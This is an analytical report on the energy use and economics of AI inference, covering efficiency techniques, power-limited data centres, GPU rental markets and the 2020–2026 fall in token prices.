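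With sparse attention, the chip reads only some of the earlier tokens, such as the most recent few thousand. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related design, MiniMax-M1, which needs a quarter as many arithmetic operations as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens, though this is not a measurement of energy. The saving for an ordinary chat answer is probably much smaller, because a short conversation has few earlier tokens to skip.

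Mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. In Chung and colleagues' tests, a Qwen 3 model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time took 3.6 times less energy per token than a model that uses all of its 32 billion.

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again with every new message, and a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, resends its instructions and everything it has read so far. With prefix caching, the server keeps the key-value cache from the previous step and runs prefill only on the new text. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) estimates that, for a coding workload in which 0.95 billion tokens came from the cache, the GPUs would have used 190.7 kilowatt-hours without caching, 2.25 times the 84.6 they used with it. Skipping prefill also saves hardware time, though the stored cache takes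 up memory that could otherwise hold more requests.

Newer chips do more operations per joule. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 in 72 matched text cases, each with the same limit on the time between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of them, and the median saving was 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more, and the H100 tended to use less energy when users needed fast responses.

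Hardware time seems to matter more than energy for the cost of a token. Oviedo and colleagues cite benchmarks in which a B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the hourly cost of ownership rose only from $1.42 for the H100 to $1.84 for the GB200, which uses the same generation of GPU as the B200. At 2.8 times the output for 1.3 times the hourly cost, each token costs about 54% less. Electricity was roughly a tenth of the cost of an H100, so a 35% energy saving accounts for only about 4 of those 54 percentage points. The exact split is uncertain because the figures come from different tests, but electricity would be the main source of the saving only if the figures were very wrong.

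### Slower chips and the cost of lost time

The most familiar way to save energy by lowering power is to run the chip at a lower clock speed. A slower chip can work at a lower voltage, and the power used to switch its circuits falls with both the clock speed and the square of the voltage. During decode the chip often waits for memory, so a slower clock may reduce output by only a few tokens per second. If the clock is too slow, the chip takes much longer and its constant background power cancels the savings. Chung and colleagues list clock speed and power limits among the main settings that trade time for energy, but didn't test them.

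The effect on cost depends on three numbers. Let s be electricity's share of the cost, e the fraction of energy saved per token and t the fraction of throughput lost. If the hardware is fully used, and every cost except electricity is fixed for the year, then:

new cost ÷ old cost = s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) ÷ (1 − t)

The first part is the smaller electricity bill, and the second is all other costs, spread over fewer tokens. The table applies the formula to some invented but plausible techniques, with s set to 7%.

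| Technique | Energy per token | Tokens per second | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles throughput at the same power | −50% | +100% | −50% |
| Halves power at the same throughput | −50% | 0 | −3.5% |
| Lowers the clock, with a small loss of speed | −30% | −5% | +2.8% |
| Lowers the clock, with a smaller loss of speed | −30% | −2.2% | 0 |

When electricity is 7% of the cost of inference, a method that cuts energy per token by 30% but lowers throughput by 5% makes each token almost 3% more expensive. The operator saves 2.1% of the old cost on electricity, but spreading the other 93% over fewer tokens adds 4.9%. The method lowers the cost per token only if it reduces throughput by less than about 2%.

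The operator can accept a bigger slowdown when electricity is more expensive or hardware is cheaper. If power costs three times as much, Epoch's model puts electricity at 18% of the cost, and the largest acceptable slowdown rises to about 6%. On the second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues studied, electricity is more than three-quarters of the cost, and a 30% energy saving would be worth having even if the chips ran at half speed.

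The calculation also assumes there is demand for every token the chips can produce. When demand is low, such as at night, slowing the chips' clock doesn't reduce the number of tokens sold, so the operator keeps the whole saving, up to 2.1% of the cost. Techniques that raise throughput help more when demand is high. If a data centre's chips are idle half the time, doubling their speed leaves them idle three-quarters of the time, and costs fall only if the operator finds more customers or buys fewer chips next time.

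Cost and energy therefore often fall together without one causing the other. Batching, lower precision and newer chips reduce both because they produce more tokens per second of chip time. In the FP8 tests with the largest batches, energy and cost each fell by 11%, but electricity accounted for less than one percentage point of the cost reduction. At medium batch sizes, cost fell by the same 11% with no energy saving. Energy per token and cost per token are probably closely correlated over the years, but that correlation is weak evidence of how much saving electricity alone lowers cost.

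### From tokens to answers

People want answers, and a technique can lower the energy per token while raising the energy per answer. Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the energy of a batch of requests as a fixed part plus a part that grows with each step of output:

energy = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per step

The fixed part is mainly prefill. In a test of a small Llama model on an H200, with 16 requests at once and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 cut energy per output token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, because the server spread the prefill over more tokens. Total energy for the batch rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930. A seller who charges per token would see its energy cost per output token fall by about 90%, while the customer would pay for about 51 times as many output tokens.

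Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, have the same effect on a larger scale. In Chung's tests, a graduate-level science question with reasoning on took 4,625 joules on average, 25 times the 184 joules for a chat message with reasoning off. The difference arose because the answers were ten times as long and their long caches left room for fewer requests at once.

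Yang and Armour compared the same models with reasoning on and off in 44 pairs of runs. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the benchmark score by a median of 4.5 points, but lowered it in eight pairs. Some of these losses came from the study's limit on answer length, which cut off many reasoning models before they finished.

Choosing a suitable model can save more energy than any technique for running it. In Yang and Armour's study, most configurations used more energy than another that scored at least as well, with a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much. In one extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Google's Gemma-4-26B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49. Gemma also used less hardware time, although Yang and Armour don't put a price on that saving. Scaled to match the speed of one RTX PRO 6000, the accelerators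 they tested cost $24,000–34,000 second-hand, and running them all year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $500–1,700. Even for the one that uses the most electricity, it would take 14 years for the electricity to cost as much as the hardware.

Shortening a prompt can increase energy use. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) tested software that deletes the words a model seems to need least. The paper's matched comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat comes from a set of more than 28,000 calls to commercial models. When the software cut prompts to 30% of their length, DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798, and its estimated energy use rose by up to 2,140%. GPT-4o-mini's results were mixed, with some savings when the software halved the prompts.

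The evidence behind these numbers is fairly weak. Johnson estimated energy from token counts, so the huge increase mostly reflects the longer answers, and the formula was off by about 40% on average in a preliminary check against a real meter. Even with full prompts, the models passed only 26% of the tests, which included school maths problems and short Python functions. That surprisingly low rate may point to a fault in the set-up. With mild compression, the pass rate dropped to 1.5%. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a damaged prompt can lead a model to produce long, unfocused answers, and output tokens take more energy than input tokens and usually cost the customer more.

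Energy per token and energy per answer differ most for agents. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted a four-parameter formula to measurements of 13 models on H100s. The formula has separate terms for prefill, reading the cache during decode, and the remaining work on each new token. Its predictions were off by 12% on average. They then applied it to agent requests, whose median prompt is about 68,000 tokens, compared with roughly 1,000 for ordinary requests.

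An agent request used 13 times as much energy as an ordinary request, or 4.8 times as much with prefix caching. The reported percentages imply that, without caching, the agent request's prefill takes about 9 times the energy of an entire ordinary request and its decode about 4 times. Caching removes 93% of the prefill energy but does not reduce decode energy. During decode, the chip rereads the 68,000 cached tokens for every token it writes, and this accounts for 86% of the remaining energy.

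These figures are calculated from a formula, not measured on a working agent. The formula was fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token, and it has no separate term for batch size, so the multiple could differ for a mixture-of-experts model on a crowded server. Still, falling energy per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper service, because when a customer moves from chat to agents, the extra energy per request could cancel out a fivefold improvement in efficiency.

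### Commercial services

Outsiders can't directly measure the energy use of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they rely on company disclosures and estimates. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares Google's published figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps with Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query. These figures don't show that Gemini is more efficient, because a few very long answers raise an average but hardly affect a median. Google's figure would be lower even if both companies ran identical systems.

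Google's figure is the more informative of the two because Google measured its whole fleet and counted idle machines. Neither company gives the query length, the hardware or the mix of models. Google's figure also covers only text, and readers can't infer much from an average or median about how much energy the longest requests use.

At these rates, someone who asks 20 questions a day uses 1.8 to 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost the operator 15 to 21 cents at Epoch's electricity price. Halving the energy per answer would save at most about 10 cents per user per year. Even if the operator passed on all of it, that would hardly bring in anyone who can't afford AI today.

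Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, estimated the energy of a typical query independently. Their formula is the relation between power and speed with the data centre's overhead added:

watt-hours per query = PUE × server power in kilowatts × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

A 300-token answer takes 0.31 watt-hours if a server with eight H100s draws 7.1 kilowatts, the PUE is 1.2 and the server produces 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. The study's median for models with more than 200 billion parameters is also 0.31 watt-hours, based on 10,000 random draws of power, PUE and answer length, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60. This median is close to the companies' figures. Older estimates of up to 2.9 watt-hours assumed that servers handled requests one at a time. For reasoning queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the study's estimate is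 3.9 watt-hours.

They also expect an 8- to 20-fold reduction in energy from improvements that companies have already adopted or soon will. Better hardware alone would cut the median from 0.31 watt-hours to 0.16, better serving software alone to 0.11, and better models alone to 0.08. These gains multiply when combined. Their model uses one multiplier for both higher throughput and lower energy per query. Much of the evidence for that multiplier concerns throughput, such as a two- to threefold gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Tripling the speed cuts energy to a third only if power stays the same. Most of the predicted energy saving would therefore also cut hardware time, and most of the money saved would come from using the hardware for less time.

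Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no company has published how the energy use of its models compares. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimates the energy use of closed models with CLEER, a method it released in September 2026. The group first measured more than 20 open models on known hardware, in over 2,400 test runs with different batch sizes and settings. It then matched each closed model to the open models most similar in speed and behaviour, and estimated its energy use from the power those open models drew. It calibrated the results against the few figures that companies have disclosed. Google serves Gemini on chips of its own design, which outsiders can't meter, so the group bases its Gemini estimates on Google's published energy figure and on how fast the models respond.

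Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* includes host computers, idle capacity and cooling in its energy figures, and gives every model the same number of tokens to process. A model that usually writes longer answers than others therefore looks more efficient than it would be in practice.

Other researchers also start from response times. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) used them in *This Is Taking Too Long* to infer which GPU a service runs on. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) matches a service to a local set-up with the same response time and uses that set-up's energy as the estimate. These methods can't show whether energy and hardware time move together, because they assume a link between the two. If a provider lowered its chips' clock speed to save electricity, its answers would arrive later, and an estimate based on time alone would probably rise.

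With that caveat, CLEER estimates that energy for the same task varies more than 30-fold between models, and that the companies' most capable models use nearly four times as much energy as their light ones. It also estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. This is more than the 13-fold increase in the SIMPLE calculation, but a session can contain many requests.

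Newer models are no more efficient than older ones in CLEER's estimates. Yang and Armour also found no clear trend by release date in open models' energy use per benchmark point. Scores rose over time, so developers seem to have used much of the improvement to produce better answers.

CLEER also compares energy with price. In about one in five pairs of models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use.

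## Capacity: what efficiency is worth when a data centre cannot get more power

In Epoch's 7% figure, a saved joule is worth the price the operator pays for electricity, which makes sense for an operator who can always buy more. But a data centre that already draws all the power its grid connection allows can use the saved joule to produce tokens it couldn't otherwise have produced, and those may be worth far more than the electricity.

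A megawatt drawn all year costs about $0.7 million at Epoch's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article based on company filings and disclosures, reports that AI data centres earn $9.7–18.7 million per megawatt a year on five-year contracts and about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Construction costs, including hardware, come to $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years. After these costs, the cheapest five-year contract leaves almost nothing, while a short contract leaves around $30 million. Depending on the contract, an extra megawatt can therefore be worth anywhere from very little to about forty times the cost of its electricity.

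### The token production function

*Position* gives a formula for a data centre's output:

tokens per second = min(K ÷ c, P ÷ e) × U

The chips can perform K arithmetic operations per second and each token needs c operations, so the chips can produce at most K ÷ c tokens per second. The computing equipment receives P watts of power and each token takes e joules, so the power supply allows at most P ÷ e tokens per second. The site's output cannot exceed the smaller of these two limits. U is utilisation, a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for uneven demand, queues and half-empty batches. Published measurements of U range from 0.3 to 0.7.

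A site is power-limited if the power ceiling is lower and chip-limited if the chip ceiling is lower. Raising the higher ceiling does not increase output. Economists call this a Leontief, or fixed-proportions, production function. *Position* uses it as a short-run approximation, because over several years an operator can spend more on efficient chips and so need less power. The formula also holds answer quality and service speed fixed. Otherwise, switching to a worse model could count as an increase in output.

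P is the site's total power divided by its PUE. The industry average PUE is about 1.56, and the best sites reach 1.08–1.09. Of every 100 megawatts, an average site delivers 64 to its computing equipment, and a site with a PUE of 1.09 delivers 92. If power is the limit and there are chips to use it, improving cooling alone to move from the average PUE to 1.09 would yield 43% more tokens.

### A 100-megawatt site

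Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its computing equipment, each token takes 2 joules, and utilisation is 0.5. The power ceiling is then 50 million tokens per second. The table shows the effect, in millions of tokens per second, of halving the energy per token without making the chips faster.

| Site | Chip ceiling | Power ceiling, before and after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
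| Power-limited | 100 | 50 → 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Chip-limited | 40 | 50 → 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Chips matched to power | 50 | 50 → 100 | 25 | 25 |

The power-limited site doubles its output, producing almost 800 trillion more tokens a year. Those tokens would sell for about $390 million at the 50 cents per million that OpenAI charges for output from GPT-6 Luna. The chip-limited site produces the same number of tokens as before but uses 20 megawatts less power, which saves about $15 million a year at Epoch's electricity price.

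The power-limited site in the table has twice as many chips as it can run, which few operators would choose. Builders presumably buy about as many chips as the site can power, as in the last row. At such a site, the halving makes chips the limit, and output doesn't change until the operator buys more. SemiAnalysis estimates in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that 100 megawatts supports about 48,000 GB300 chips. Using the freed power would take another 48,000 chips, or roughly 670 racks, which would cost about $3.3 billion at $5 million per rack.

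Once those chips are in place, the site produces twice as many tokens with the same building and electricity bill, but its hardware cost doubles. Only the building and electricity costs per token halve, so the total cost per token falls by 10–13%, the same saving as from building a smaller site.

A power limit can even make a technique worthwhile that would otherwise lose money. When power is plentiful, lowering the chips' clock speed to use 30% less energy per token, with a 5% loss of speed, raises the cost per token by almost 3%. But each chip then draws about a third less power, so a power-limited site can run 50% more chips and produce 43% more tokens. Hardware cost per token still rises by about 5%, but spreading the building and electricity costs over the extra output lowers the total cost per token by 1–4%. The grid connection limits the site's peak power, so the operator has to keep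 the clock speed down all the time, not just on average.

Other techniques increase output whether a site is limited by power or by chips. *Position* gives the example of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing the key-value cache, which lets a chip serve two to three times as many requests at once. It concludes that a site limited to 100 megawatts could produce two to three times as many tokens without extra power. The estimate is probably optimistic, because each step takes longer when the batch is larger. But a chip-limited site would get the same gain without buying chips. Scarce power makes a real difference to the value of techniques that save energy without making the chips faster, and the operator usually has to buy more chips to use those techniques fully.

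### Which limit applies

It is hard to tell from published figures whether a site is power-limited. *Position* tests for this by comparing the power available per operation with the energy the workload needs per operation, and applies the test to an H100 running a model described as 65B-class. The chip draws 700 watts and each token takes 3.5 joules, so power allows 200 tokens per second. At its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, with 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the chip could produce 2,500 tokens per second. By this measure, the chip is heavily power-limited.

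Chips that wait for memory during decode don't reach their peak speed, though. *Position* says realistic speeds are 5 to 10 times lower, and that at those speeds the same chip counts as limited by compute. Its own figures don't quite support this, since 250 to 500 tokens per second is still more than 200. Its operations per token also imply a model with 200 billion parameters, and using 65 billion would widen the gap.

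More electricity wouldn't help this H100 in either case, because it already draws all the power it is designed for. A more practical test of whether a site is power-limited is whether its operator could sell more tokens with another megawatt and no new chips. If not, the site isn't power-limited in the sense that matters for the claim about access. *Position* recommends using realised speed, not peak speed, which at least avoids classing nearly every site as short of power.

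The paper also divides the history of inference into periods and argues that power has been a binding limit since 2025. Its chart shows data centres' electricity use, which was 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024. The International Energy Agency expects it to reach 945 by 2030. This growth makes shortages more likely, but it doesn't show that operators had chips they couldn't power. *Position* also doesn't claim that electricity alone sets the price of AI.

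### What was scarce in 2025 and 2026

There is good evidence that limited access to power delayed data-centre construction. Ostrovsky says data centres turned to on-site gas plants because grid connection points were scarce. According to *Position*, permits and construction for large grid additions take 5 to 10 years, while developers release new models every 3 to 6 months. A June 2026 headline on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, quotes an executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, as calling powered building space the main constraint on AI infrastructure.

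Companies can bypass the grid much faster than they can expand it. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably manage to supply enough power, because energy costs little compared with hardware and a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Electricity's small share of costs therefore also weakens the argument that efficiency is valuable when power is limited, since companies with enough money may not face that limit for long.

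Local opposition may slow new power projects for data centres. In September 2026, *Air pollution from data center power projects is a rising concern* (Rives, 2026) described objections to a gas project for data centres in rural Ohio. In Pennsylvania, advocacy groups were challenging an air quality permit for a 4.4-gigawatt project ten months after the state issued it.

The grid may also have more room than the queues suggest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that it could accommodate another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. That equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. This would be technically difficult, but the estimate suggests that power is short mostly at a few peak hours, so saving energy at other times, such as on a mild night, does little to relieve the shortage.

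Chips and memory were also scarce. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of server memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, so some operators slowed or abandoned their projects. Lead times for new deployments of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, stretched into June and July. The same demand pushed up prices for gas turbines and data centre space, so power was getting more expensive too.

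The shortage of parts continued into the summer. 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, which relays reporting by the US news outlet The Information, quotes a seller of Nvidia servers who said component costs could swing by up to 40% in a week. Memory had the largest effect. One cloud executive said GB300 racks cost 10–15% above what he considered the normal price, although their price was now rising by only about 1% a month.

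Saving electricity wouldn't revive a project that an operator dropped because servers had become too expensive. Power and affordable servers were both in short supply, but the two shortages probably affected different companies, and no source shows how much of the world's AI capacity each one limited.

### What chip rents show

Rental prices are the best public measure of how scarce AI computing is. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, and in its index the price of an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These figures are midpoints of the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which SemiAnalysis' dashboard gives as $1.45–1.95 in October and $2.00–2.70 in March. A contract at the 25th percentile in March therefore cost more than one at the 75th percentile in October. Chips for rent by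 the hour, without a contract, had sold out by February.

SemiAnalysis sells pricing data and helps to arrange some rentals, so it has an interest in an active market. Its method may also understate sudden price moves, because the hourly indices reject implausibly large jumps in an input, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The H100 is the only chip for which the methodology supplements market prices with survey answers.

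Cloud companies' price rises are further evidence of this. 潘 reports that Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand prices by about 30% on 1 June 2026. Amazon's cloud business then raised prices by about 20% from 1 July for capacity blocks, which reserve chips for a set period. Small and medium-sized customers who rent on demand were affected first, and cloud companies may also have been steering servers towards their largest customers. A shortage of computing can therefore narrow access both by raising prices and by leaving some customers unserved.

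Rising rents could reflect a shortage of either chips or power, because a rented H100 comes with a building and a power supply. The prices of old chips are better evidence of which was short. If power had been the only limit, operators would have wanted to replace their H100s with newer chips that produce more tokens per joule. Instead, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, some until 2028. This suggests that new chips were hard to get, or too expensive, even for operators who already had the power. The evidence isn't conclusive, because H100s remain good value for some training work.

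By late November there were weak signs that the shortage was easing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for the week to 28 November, when the B300 fell to $10.85 an hour but the B200 rose to $9.52, and the H100 and H200 also became more expensive. These are "implied" prices, so they aren't comparable with the one-year contract prices in SemiAnalysis's index. One week's fall for one chip also doesn't mean much, since an executive at a model developer had seen prices double in a month or two that summer and then slip back within two weeks.

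The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they now need. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had heard of companies subletting parts of their clusters, but it took this as a sign of how valuable the chips had become. If enough companies sublet servers because they had overcommitted, the added supply would lower rents.

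### From more tokens to lower prices

When sellers can't meet demand, a small cost saving gives them little reason to cut prices. They cut prices when they have to find buyers for more tokens. Suppose power-limited sites produce 30% of all tokens, and all of them slow their chips' clocks and use the freed power to run new chips. Their output rises by 43%, and the market's by 13%. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the price has to fall by about 11% for buyers to take up the extra tokens. It has to fall by 22% if the elasticity is 0.5, but by only 6% if it is 2.

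The 30% is invented, but even the smallest of these price falls is larger than the 3.5% that halving the electricity bill could achieve if providers passed on the whole saving. SemiAnalysis described demand in early 2026 as "relatively inelastic (for now)", because customers gained several times what they spent on AI tools. If so, extra supply could have lowered prices considerably.

The calculation assumes that the new chips add to the total number in use. In a worldwide chip shortage, the chips one site installs with its freed power would otherwise have gone to another site, so moving them hardly changes total output. Slowing the clock would then reduce the world's supply of tokens by up to 5%, because every chip produces less. When chips are scarce, engineers have to get more tokens out of each chip to increase supply, and a technique that saves only electricity doesn't do that.

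More supply doesn't always lower chip rents, either. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of model use, weighted by tokens, fell 39% from October to November while chip rents rose. The article attributes the fall to competition between sellers. But this average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so the drop isn't evidence that the same service became cheaper to produce.

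Contract prices suggest that buyers and sellers expect the scarcity to pass. Customers pay about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of a few months, but less than half that on five-year contracts. Some of the difference is a discount for certainty, but few owners would lock in the lower rate if they expected the higher one to last. Once an operator can buy as much power as it wants, saving a megawatt is again worth only what the operator would have paid for it. In Epoch's model, that is $1.6–2.2 million a year, including the cost of the building.

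## Price records: what has driven the price of AI services

Price lists for AI models go back to June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens. Researchers' estimates from these lists range from the price halving about every ten weeks to it hardly falling at all, because they hold different things constant when they compare prices.

### How far prices have fallen

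*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses the prices of 318 models on one day in March 2026, taken from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many sellers. It also uses 62 older list prices that Du collected by hand. Google sold Gemini 2.0 Flash for 10 cents per million input tokens in February 2025. GPT-3, a far less capable model, had cost 600 times as much.

Du then sorted the models into tiers by price and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each tier:

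price = starting price × e^(−λt)

half-life = ln 2 ÷ λ

Here t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life is the time it takes for the price to halve.

| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Half-life | Variation in price that the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.1 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50–5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.6 years | 3% |

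Du compares these half-lives with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Prices for cheap models halved in less time than that, while flagship prices didn't fall steadily. The curves fit loosely, and sorting models by price partly determines the result, because a model that sells for less than $5 can't count as a flagship, however good it is. GPT-4, at $30, appears both in Du's list of flagships and as the starting point of the mid-tier decline. But later price lists show much the same pattern.

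In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) instead compared prices for models of similar ability. They grouped models by a score from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks, then tracked the lowest price in each group on OpenRouter. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years.

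The average price customers paid barely changed, though. Through 2025 it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers had moved to better models, and the median score of the tokens they bought rose from 0.3 to 0.44.

A model equivalent to the best of 2023 now costs about 3 cents per million input tokens, while today's flagships cost $8, more than 250 times as much. If access means any use at all, price is now almost irrelevant, but the thousandfold fall is little evidence of wider access to the best models. The thousandfold figure is also generous, because it follows the lowest price in each group, and a small model that does well on tests may do worse in ordinary use.

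### What customers paid in 2026

The average price fell quickly in 2026. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, calculates an effective price from what its American customers pay for tokens. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reported a drop from $10 per million tokens to $2.50 in the year to March 2025. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the price peaked at $1.15 in March 2026 and was down to 68 cents by early September. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported a further 21% fall in the month before 11 November.

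The 41% fall from March to September looks larger because it starts from a peak. Ramp gives an average of 72 cents for April, so if it used the same method both times, most of the fall came within weeks of the peak. Ramp's customers are also unusual, in that 1% of them account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

Ramp attributes the fall to sellers cutting their prices and customers switching to mid-priced models, some because their employers had made these the default. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from its August peak of 53% to 45% in September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that between the start of August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents.

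OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a steeper fall. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November, partly because customers changed what they bought. Agents, which resend a long history at every step, sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, and sellers charge much less for cached text. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much.

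An average price can therefore fall without any seller changing a price. Suppose cached input is priced at 1 unit per token, uncached input at 8 and output at 28. If a chat customer's tokens are 80% uncached input and 20% output, the average price is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 28 = 12. If an agent's tokens are 99% input, with nine-tenths of that input cached, the average is 0.891 × 1 + 0.099 × 8 + 0.01 × 28, or just under 2. That is 84% lower, which happens to match the fall that OpenRouter measured.

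The actual fall in price had more than one cause. Human users, whose habits probably changed less than agents' did, saw their price fall by about half, from 82 cents per million tokens in early January to 41 cents in early November. Agents' average price fell from $1.00 to 12 cents over the same months.

List prices show how sellers changed their own prices. The table gives input and output prices per million tokens. Prices for the spring flagship models come from the venture investor Tunguz, and the rest come from Willison.

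| Seller | Flagship, spring 2026 | Flagship, November 2026 | Small model, mid-2026 | Small model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | GPT-5.6 Luna: $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Claude Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $2 / $12 | Gemini 4 Carbon: $2 / $10 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: $0.25 / $1.50 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: $1.50 / $7.50 |

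OpenAI and Anthropic charge more for their best models than they did in the spring, partly because both have added a new top tier. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which was Anthropic's flagship in the spring. The prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's small models fell by at least 90% in less than six months. Google raised the prices of its small models, and it scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to double on 1 December.

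### Testing the role of electricity

Electricity was never a large enough part of the price to explain the long fall. Even the old estimate of 2.9 watt-hours per chatbot answer, which is far too high for a busy server, comes to 26 joules per token for a 400-token answer. At Epoch's electricity price, a million of those tokens would use 60 cents of electricity. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and equivalent models now cost about 3 cents. Eliminating energy use entirely would therefore account for at most 60 cents of that $29.97 fall, or 2%.

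Sellers also charge very different prices for tokens that take the same energy. Willison reports that Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2, but $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let Meta use their data. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that in August DeepSeek introduced a half-price rate for off-peak hours. Google planned to double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon overnight without expecting the model's power use to double.

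Many companies run identical open-weight models in different places, so their prices could show whether local power costs matter, but no study appears to have tested this. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for the same open model vary widely between hosts, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) that reached 1.7 for some models. Hosts with faster output tended to charge more, while other measures of quality, such as the delay before an answer starts, had no clear effect on price. They did not include electricity prices.

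A rough calculation suggests that power costs explain little of this variation. In Epoch's model, a host that pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour has total costs about 9% higher than one that pays 5 cents. If half the hosts paid each rate and all of them charged in proportion to cost, the coefficient of variation of their prices would be only 0.04.

The same comparison can be made in cents. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses a formula to estimate that a model with 120 billion parameters needs 0.37 joules per output token. A million tokens then take 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs the host with cheap power 0.5 cents and the host with expensive power 1.6 cents. Including cooling and the rest of the server might double this 1-cent difference, but it would still be small compared with the 9 cents that Doubleword takes off its V4-Flash price for customers who can wait.

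Different hosts sometimes charge the same price for a model. After Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, seven hosts offered it on OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 for input and $15 for output. The hosts are unlikely to have all been paying the same for power. However, Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which may have kept their prices similar.

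Zhou cites a test of K3 in which a server with eight B300 chips processed about 4.05 million input tokens and 4.05 million output tokens an hour. At $8.99 per chip-hour, renting the server would cost about $17.70 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, close to the $18 that Moonshot charged. If each chip draws as much power as a GB300, the electricity for those two million tokens costs 35 cents, or 2% of the price.

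*Position* suggests that price differences between regions are consistent with power shortages in some of them, but doesn't adjust the prices for quality, speed, caching or subsidy.

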